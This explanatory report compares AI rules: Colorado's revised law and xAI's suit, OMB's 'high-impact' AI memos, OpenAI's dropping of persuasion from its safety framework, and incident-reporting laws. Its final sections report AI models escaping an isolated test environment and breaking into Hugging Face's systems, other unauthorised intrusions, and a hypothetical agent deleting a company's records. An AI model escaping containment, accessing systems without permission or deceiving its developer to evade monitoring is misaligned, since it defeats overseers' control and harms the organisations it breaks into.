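xAI, the company behind Grok, sued on 9 April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection. xAI argues that developing an AI model is a form of expression. The US Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate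 a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

xAI and Weiser agreed to pause the case while legislators considered a replacement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), of 27 April, covers any replacement passed in that session, so it applies to the 2026 law. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules. Weiser may not begin enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order is not limited to violations by xAI.

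If the office adopted the rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and the court would then need time to decide. Companies will therefore have duties from 1 January, but the attorney general will be unable to act, even later, on violations from the first weeks or months. The order does not stop a rejected applicant from suing an employer for discrimination under other laws.

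The new law may also weaken xAI's case. The complaint challenged a duty on developers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and that duty no longer exists. xAI could amend the complaint to challenge the documentation duties, but telling a customer about a product's known limitations is a lighter burden than taking care to prevent discriminatory results. The law may also exclude general chatbots such as Grok if they meet certain conditions.

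### The new name and the deleted duties

Most of the change in responsibility comes from the deleted duties rather than the new name. If Colorado's 2024 law had said "covered ADMT" instead of "high-risk AI system", the hotel would still have needed to take reasonable care and assess the tool. Under the 2026 law, it would owe the applicant only the notice, explanation, correction and review even if the legislature had kept "high-risk". The revised definitions account for some of the change, because they bring in simple scoring programs and can leave out general chatbots.

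California's rules for "automated decisionmaking technology" also start to apply on 1 January 2027, but they cover different tools and impose different duties from Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado also covers tools that guide or assist. A recruiter who understands a tool's scores, considers the other evidence and has authority to decide would take the tool outside California's rules, but Colorado's could still cover it. California, on the other hand, often requires companies to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human.

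The change of name could still affect how companies behave. The "high-risk" label signals to a company's staff that a system may hurt someone, while "automated decision-making technology" only describes what the system does. The US federal government still uses a label that refers to the stakes, "high-impact", for comparable systems. The plainer name might instead help more companies recognise that the law could cover them, since an employer that uses a simple points formula may not think of it as AI. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility, and companies' behaviour under the two Colorado laws cannot yet be compared because neither has applied.

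There is some evidence that the old term kept its political force. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 Trump administration proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although the state had already repealed it. But on its rulemaking page, the attorney general's office calls even the 2024 law the "Automated Decision-Making Technology Act", so readers could easily miss that the earlier law was about high-risk AI and had much stricter duties.

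The 2026 law requires the attorney general to report to legislators, in January 2028 and January 2029, how many enforcement actions the office has brought against developers and how many against deployers. These reports will show whom the state pursues for missing documents, notices and reviews, but not how often the technology discriminates, because companies no longer have to report that to the state.

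## US federal agencies: merging "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI

A US federal agency that uses AI to review benefit claims or identify suspects is a deployer. It may also be the developer, but agencies often buy their systems. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the system's origin.

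The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The Biden administration's memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), required special precautions for two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI.

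Under both memos, an agency that has not taken the required precautions must stop using the system unless an exception applies. Neither memo imposes fines. The memos also create no rights for the public, so someone wrongly refused a benefit would need another legal basis for a claim.

### Two categories in 2024

AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

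OMB also listed 14 groups of purposes for each category, such as screening job applicants (rights) and controlling traffic systems (safety). It presumed that AI belonged in a category if an agency used it "to control or significantly influence" an activity on that category's list. Both lists had the same entry on medical uses, so a diagnostic tool could fall into both categories.

The two categories shared a set of minimum practices, but rights-impacting AI had extra ones on discrimination, adverse decisions, public consultation, appeals and opting out. An agency that classified a system as only safety-impacting could skip the extra ones.

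### What counts as high-impact

The 2024 and 2025 definitions both use "a principal basis", but the 2025 presumption is narrower because it applies to a listed purpose only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. Brookings describes the threshold as having moved from "control or significantly influence" to "the principal basis", which is true of the lists but not of the definitions.

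The "a" in "a principal basis" matters because a decision can have several principal bases. A footnote in M-25-22, OMB's companion memo on purchasing, misstates the definition as "the primary basis". An official who relied on that footnote could exclude a system whose score counted as much as a human interview.

The merged list has 15 groups of purposes. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that it omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The list also has no entry for detecting emotions, monitoring students or advising on child custody. These uses can still qualify under the general definition. But neither the definition nor the list includes environmental damage, so a system that controls industrial emissions might qualify only if it also threatened something like human health.

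OMB also changed who can decide that a presumed use does not qualify. In 2024, only an agency's chief AI officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision, and OMB sees it on request. Agencies must still publish summaries of these decisions.

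Officials who run a programme may understand its AI better than a chief AI officer, but they have more to lose if the system has to be paused. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says chief AI officers should now be "change agents and AI advocates", which could make them less inclined to overrule a colleague who wants to avoid the extra work.

### The minimum practices compared

| Practice | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
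|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test in realistic conditions; do not use the AI if the results are inadequate | Test before deployment and plan how to reduce risks | Kept, in less detail |
| Impact assessment | Do not use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | Describe benefits, impacts and costs; the person accepting the risk must sign | Kept, with a signature instead of the benefit test |
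| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review "where feasible" | Weakened |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions the AI may not make without additional oversight | Provide "suitable" oversight | Weakened |
| Notice to people affected | Tell people about the AI when they use a service; notify them of adverse decisions (rights only) | No general duty to notify individuals | Dropped |
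| Checks for discrimination | Compare results across demographic groups and reduce disparities (rights only) | Plan for and monitor unlawful discrimination | Weakened |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable (rights only) | Only in pilot programmes, when possible | Dropped for ordinary use |
| Appeals | Human review where practicable (rights only) | Human review and appeal "when appropriate", for all high-impact AI | Kept and extended |
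| Waivers | The chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations | The same | Kept |

With a single category, OMB had to apply each rights-only practice to every high-impact use or remove it. This may have made the opt-out requirement harder to keep, because opting out makes little sense for a system that controls a dam. But the 2024 requirement already applied only "where practicable", and OMB could have kept that qualification. OMB did extend appeals to uses that had been only safety-impacting.

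The 2025 memo also exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer approves them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption lets agencies learn from a trial before doing a full assessment, although the trial may involve real decisions about people.

### What suppliers must provide

The memos bind agencies, so a supplier's duties depend on its contract. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets out terms for those contracts. Suppliers must give an agency the access and time to evaluate a system independently, and the agency should use test data that the supplier cannot see. Agencies should also require suppliers to provide enough information for the impact assessment, and OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers monitor performance and correct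 unacceptable behaviour.

M-24-10 had made similar recommendations about documentation and testing. M-25-22 turns some of these into required contract terms. The terms are not necessarily new, because M-25-22 replaced another Biden-era memo on purchasing, M-24-18. M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, or AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally.

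The agency remains responsible for the precautions even when only the supplier can explain how the model works. A small agency with little bargaining power may struggle to get that explanation. The larger shift in responsibility is to the affected person, who may now have to find out without the agency's help that AI was involved.

### A fraud model under both memos

Suppose a federal agency buys a model that scores disability claims for signs of fraud. An employee reviews the claims with the highest scores and decides whether to suspend payment.

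Both memos list the detection of benefits fraud. Under the 2024 memo, the agency had to presume that the model was rights-impacting if the score significantly influenced the outcome, though the chief AI officer could still decide that the score was not a principal basis for suspending anyone. Under the 2025 memo, the presumption applies only if the score is a principal basis, and the official in charge of the programme could decide whether it is. The model can be high-impact even though an employee is involved, because OMB says this is possible with or without human oversight. If the employee nearly always follows the score, there is a strong case that it is a principal basis.

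Under either memo, if the model qualifies, the agency must test it, assess its impact, train the employee and offer an appeal. The 2024 memo also required the agency to compare the model's accuracy across demographic groups and to notify claimants when use of the AI led to a suspension. The 2025 memo requires neither, so claimants could appeal without knowing about the score and might dispute their medical records when the real problem was an error in the model.

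The claimant would have had no right to opt out in 2024 either, because OMB exempted AI used solely to detect fraud. OMB also did not expect agencies to consult the people they were investigating, but it told agencies to consider consulting outside experts or civil society groups.

### How agencies reclassified their uses

Agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses, excluding military and intelligence uses. Brookings counted 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the 2024 inventories, or 16.5% of the total, and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3%.

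The lower share is weak evidence of a looser standard. NASA reported 425 uses in 2025, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research and development, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only one of the 425 is high-impact, and without NASA the 2025 share would be about 14%.

Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the two years, which gives a better comparison. Of those that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting, 175 (about 85%) became high-impact and 32 did not. Another eight gained the label for the first time. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, such as a system that helps FBI offices triage threats. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision, so the wording of the threshold gave them a way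 to remove uses from the merged category.

Agencies also listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the same reason, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it was much easier to tell whether AI was part of a decision than whether it was a principal basis. But a test based on whether AI was part of a decision could also cover a tool that only sorts letters before a person reads them.

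The merger removed some information from the inventories. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report whether a use is high-impact, but not whether it could affect rights or safety, so researchers now have to read the descriptions to count the two separately. For deployed high-impact uses, the guidance has nine questions about risk management, including one on appeals, but none about notice or opting out.

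### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when its reporters contacted 28 agencies.

- The Department of Veterans Affairs answered the risk questions for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or returned them to development.
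- The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
- The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot products.
- The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had not published updated inventories.

The Energy Department's change may have been correct, since staff can use a general office assistant without basing important decisions on it. But the change also exempted both products from the precautions, and the department did not respond to FedScoop's questions. At Homeland Security, the missing update left the public unable to check the safeguards on Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by facial matching. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than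 50 days.

Brookings found that agencies' AI inventories lacked some required risk management information for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. Agencies had begun publishing these inventories in January and some filled gaps in April, so the figure does not measure compliance after the deadline. Agencies may also have taken precautions that they did not report.

Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not classify as high-impact. Removing the high-impact label exempts a system from every minimum practice, so an agency that can justify removing it has little need for a waiver.

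### Simpler rules and unequal resources

The law firm Perkins Coie says in *White House unveils updated AI guidelines federal agencies* that merging the two categories simplifies agencies' assessments and narrows their focus. An agency no longer has to decide which of two overlapping lists a medical tool belongs on. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the new memo kept many of the old practices, and saw this as a sign of broad support for safeguards. Agencies had therefore been preparing since March 2024, which makes the missed deadline harder to excuse.

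The Federation of American Scientists describes the 2025 approach as "more flexible" and "agency-driven". FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* shows how much agencies' procedures vary. The Department of Transportation has a specialist review committee and a tracking system, and the Energy Department created a working group and a checklist. Other agencies only briefly described how they would assess a high-impact use if they had one.

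Agencies need staff to carry out these procedures. Taka Ariga, a former AI chief at the government's personnel office, doubted that agencies could deliver on the memo after losing AI specialists to workforce cuts, according to FedManager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*. The 2024 memo also relied on agencies to assess themselves, but agencies now have more discretion over how often to review a system and when to offer an appeal. The protection a person receives therefore depends more on which agency makes the decision.

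### Later guidance

A later OMB memo on political neutrality in AI requires suppliers to disclose more. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, they must provide documents on a model's training, risk mitigation and test scores, as well as user guides and a way for users to give feedback. These documents could help with an impact assessment, although OMB requires them for a different purpose. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, introduced its own AI contract rules on 19 October, with some changes that industry groups had requested.

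In August the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not need the additional precautions, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). OMB's list includes pre-employment screening only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. A federal agency could therefore use a supporting tool without the minimum practices, whereas Colorado's new law can cover a private employer's tool that only ranks applicants for a recruiter.

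## Persuasion in OpenAI's safety framework: from a tested capability to a usage rule

The companies that develop the most capable AI models began by writing their own rules, in documents called safety frameworks. In its framework, a company lists capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises to test its models for them. It also sets thresholds, the levels at which a capability becomes dangerous, and describes the safeguards it must have in place before releasing a model that reaches one.

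OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, covered four capabilities, including persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Since then, it has addressed persuasion mainly through rules about what its models may write, rules about what customers may do, and investigations of misuse.

### Four levels of persuasion

Besides persuasion, OpenAI (2023) tracked three categories in its Preparedness Framework: cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI explained that strongly persuasive content, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce it for almost nothing.

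| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Significant help for biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
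| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI promised to test models without safeguards, including versions specially trained for the misuse in question, and then with safeguards. It could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was "high" or lower. If a model had rated "high" for persuasion, OpenAI would have had to add safeguards until the rating fell, or withhold the model, regardless of what any customer intended.

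The thresholds were loose. There is no agreed way to measure a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI itself called its levels speculative.

### How the models scored

OpenAI published its results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. In the August 2024 card for GPT-4o, persuasion was the only category to reach "medium", and it barely did so. Participants read the model's articles or talked to it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect with that of professionally written articles. The AI was not more persuasive overall, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. In a separate test of the model's voice with more than 3,800 people, conversations with the AI shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human. OpenAI rated the voice "low" for persuasion.

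To test the persuasiveness of o1, released in full in December 2024, OpenAI used a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views. Evaluators found the model's reply more persuasive than a human's about 80% to 90% of the time. In another test, one model played a con artist and tried to talk a second model into handing over money. OpenAI rated o1 "medium" as well.

No model that OpenAI released under the first framework had a "high" persuasion rating, and there is no public sign that the category ever held a model back. A "medium" rating did not restrict release. But the tests gave outsiders a public rating they could compare across models.

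### Why OpenAI took persuasion out

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI introduced five criteria for tracking a capability and wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It emphasised its definition of severe harm but did not assess persuasion against each criterion, so the last column below is an interpretation.

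| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Possible, for instance through a manipulated election, but the path is long |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Tests can measure a change of opinion, but not its effect on an election |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful, because a distorted election need not cause either |
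| Net new | An outcome that was impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably met, since nobody could then hold cheap individual conversations with millions of people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Doubtful, because opinions shift gradually and opponents can reply |

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited its own work with C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject.

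The second version also has a list of "Research Categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promised to develop better tests for them. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to this list but left persuasion off, though parts of the old persuasion category remained under other names. In 2023 OpenAI had counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as persuasion tests. In 2025 it put deception under "Undermining Safeguards" and mentioned social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy". OpenAI still planned to study whether a model could deceive its overseers or trick someone during a cyberattack, but the framework no longer covered the persuasion of voters.

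### Where the rules went

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI replaced the persuasion category with the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, models must not help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and neither users nor the companies that build applications can override this rule. A model may write a speech supporting a candidate for a general audience, but it should refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate, it should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the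 rule by pretending to be their target.

The limits on campaigning are in OpenAI's usage policies, which customers must follow. They also prohibit producing political messages at scale.

| Question | 2023 framework | Arrangement from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When does the check happen? | During development and before release | Before release for the model's refusals; after release for customers' conduct |
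| What does OpenAI examine? | How persuasive the model can be, with and without safeguards | Whether the model follows the Model Spec, and what customers do with it |
| What follows from a bad result? | OpenAI may not release the model | OpenAI corrects the model or acts against the customer |
| Who has broken a rule? | OpenAI, if it releases the model anyway | The customer who campaigns with the model; OpenAI falls short of its own aims if the model writes a targeted letter |

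Suppose a campaign worker asks ChatGPT for a persuasive speech about a candidate and uses it at a rally. The model has behaved as OpenAI intended, because the speech is for a broad audience, but the worker has broken the usage policies. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would first have had to consider whether to release a model that could write such a persuasive speech.

Only part of the responsibility moved to customers. OpenAI still writes the rules, trains its models to refuse targeted requests, investigates influence operations and says it studies how persuasive its models are. But its second framework dropped the commitment to withhold a model that was too persuasive, so no persuasion score would by itself prevent a release.

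### Reactions to the change

Fortune (2025) reported that experts had mixed reactions to the new framework. Some praised its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" on testing fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Other critics focused on persuasion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the old "critical" threshold, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires, for example by persuading officials to give up military secrets. The argument is strong against removing that level, but weaker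 for the lower levels, where the likely harms are scams and slanted articles. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also objects that persuasion did not even become a Research Category, and describes persuasion as a risk that other laboratories' frameworks had wrongly left out.

The best case for the change is that a persuasion score is a poor measure of harm. Teachers and doctors also need to persuade people, so a threshold that blocked persuasive models would block useful ones. The damage from an influence operation depends on how many people it reaches, whether they trust the source and whether anyone exposes it. OpenAI can observe some of this when it investigates real operations, but not when it tests a model in advance.

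But monitoring also has limits. Investigators look for customers who break rules, so they may miss a model that sways millions of ordinary users without anyone asking it to. They also start only after people have begun to use the model. Because testing before release and monitoring afterwards serve different purposes, the usefulness of monitoring is not a reason for OpenAI to stop publishing test results.

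### What experiments on persuasion found

Academic researchers have continued to measure persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

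These results support both sides. If special training matters more than size, someone could make a smaller, freely available model highly persuasive, and testing OpenAI's newest model would not prevent that. But the developer usually controls the training, so it can check whether its methods have made a model more persuasive. The study also shows that such checks are possible without waiting for an election.

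The finding on tailoring is awkward for the Model Spec, in which OpenAI forbids targeted political persuasion but allows the general kind. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to this distinction. In it, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Even when targeting adds little to the average effect, it can exploit someone's weaknesses, so it may still deserve a stricter rule.

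*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot about a real election could persuade voters. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about ten points. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for a study, so a campaign would probably have more trouble getting voters' attention.

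None of these studies shows that removing the category made AI more persuasive or reduced research on the subject. The clearest effect was on OpenAI's own published tests. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini, released the day after the new framework, covered the three remaining tracked categories and included no persuasion rating.

### Manipulation at Google DeepMind and in the EU code

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. When the company released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it reported that the model had not reached the threshold.

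Google DeepMind classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, and this label comes with a duty for the developer to test the model. In the dispute over Grok's fake nude images, X used the idea of misuse to put responsibility on users. Calling something misuse therefore does not determine who has to prevent it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, also requires companies that follow it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The other three risks they must always assess are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

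Persuasion therefore returned to OpenAI's safety documents as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and a Californian law, covers all four risks. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Its general definition of severe harm includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework.

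OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but has not yet defined any for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is new, and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the four levels of persuasion it published in 2023. OpenAI could reply that those levels measured how convincing a text or conversation was, while the EU is concerned with campaigns against whole populations. Still, the code asks companies to define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, including manipulation.

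The new heading gave OpenAI a reason to address manipulation again, but it did not restore the old duty. OpenAI has not published a capability level for harmful manipulation at which it would have to withhold a model.

### Emotional reliance as a safety problem

OpenAI has also become stricter about emotional reliance, another way a model can influence people. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI updated the default GPT-5 model, training it to recognise when someone treats it as their main source of emotional support and to encourage them to contact other people and seek professional help. Clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment.

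The essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, written at OpenAI, promised more tests of behaviour that could affect users emotionally. Then, in October 2025, the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for a problem that it must reduce by changing the model, although the term resembles "overreliance", the old OWASP heading that suggested the user was at fault. OpenAI also checks for the problem before release, as it once did for persuasion. The tests measure how often the model responds badly to someone who may be too attached to it, rather than how attached it could make people if someone trained it to, which is closer to what the 2023 persuasion tests measured. Emotional reliance is neither a tracked nor a research category in the Preparedness Framework, so no threshold there would stop a release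 because of it.

### The 2026 revisions

Cybersecurity remained in the framework, and OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows what that can involve. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might meet the "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a security incident involving one of its models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force.

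Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is now rewriting that framework. The company's August announcement concerns monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI also replaced the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the new version on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that manipulated its users on any subject, political or not, would violate that value. But the value guides the model's behaviour and does not commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive the model is.

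The new version also changes the list of where risks come from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two lists.

| Old source of risk | New source of risk |
|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | Failures originating with GPT |
| Execution errors | Failures originating with GPT |
| Harmful instructions | Harmful user or developer instructions |
| Harmful instructions | Third-party manipulation |

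"Developer" here means the application builder. "Third-party manipulation" means that an outsider manipulates the model, as in a prompt injection, and doesn't refer to persuading voters. Separating outsiders from users is fairer to a user whose assistant obeys an injected instruction. Mowshowitz accepts that distinction but would have kept misaligned goals separate from execution errors. OpenAI, which trained the model, would have to correct both, but the merged heading names only GPT as their source.

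## Safety incidents in state law and the labels given to misbehaving agents

OpenAI cannot rewrite state law at will, as it can its own safety framework. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In 2026 the public learned that AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' computers without permission. California said the best-known of these cases did not have to be reported.

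### What California counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
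| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

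"Frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. This change matters for agents because a model can escape its developer's control and break into a company without injuring anyone.

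### The definitions in New York and the EU

According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act originally tied its definition of a safety incident to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's term and definition instead.

One injury can now be enough, which looks like a large widening. But the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also counted some events that hurt nobody, such as a model acting without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such a disaster. An agent's harmless escape might have met that test more easily than it meets California's.

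MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had predicted that New York's governor might bring the two laws closer together, which would help answer the complaint that states were creating a "patchwork" that federal law should override. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and defines it by the result.

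| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers; deployers also have a duty to report |
| Harms covered | Death, injury or catastrophe | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
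| Events without harm | Some deception of the developer | The same | None |
| Provider's or developer's deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |

The EU separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents. According to Fortune (2026), they have 15 days to do so, or two days for the most severe incidents.

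### Choices that fall outside

Suppose a delivery company gives an agent permission to delete files, and the agent wipes the company's customer records. The company's decision allowed the damage, but California and New York don't require deployers to report it. The model's developer has nothing to report because nobody was hurt. The EU's rules for high-risk systems probably wouldn't apply either, because managing customer records is not normally a high-risk use.

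If a deployer's careless set-up led to an injury through loss of control, the developer would have to report it, but only after discovering it. SB 53 does not require deployers to tell the developer. The law's deception category covers only models that deceive their developer, so it excludes an agent that lies to a deployer's staff.

The definition of a reportable catastrophe covers users' choices unevenly. Someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon could cause one, but someone who personally directs a model through a billion-dollar cyberattack might not, because the part on cyberattacks requires the model to have acted without meaningful human oversight.

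The EU definition covers more ordinary harm. In the Colorado example, a hotel's screening tool rejected an applicant with a stammer. A similar rejection in the EU could be a serious incident if it breached equality law, whether the hotel or the tool's provider had made the mistake. It could not be a critical safety incident in California.

### A break-in that California did not count

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that California did not consider these events reportable under SB 53.

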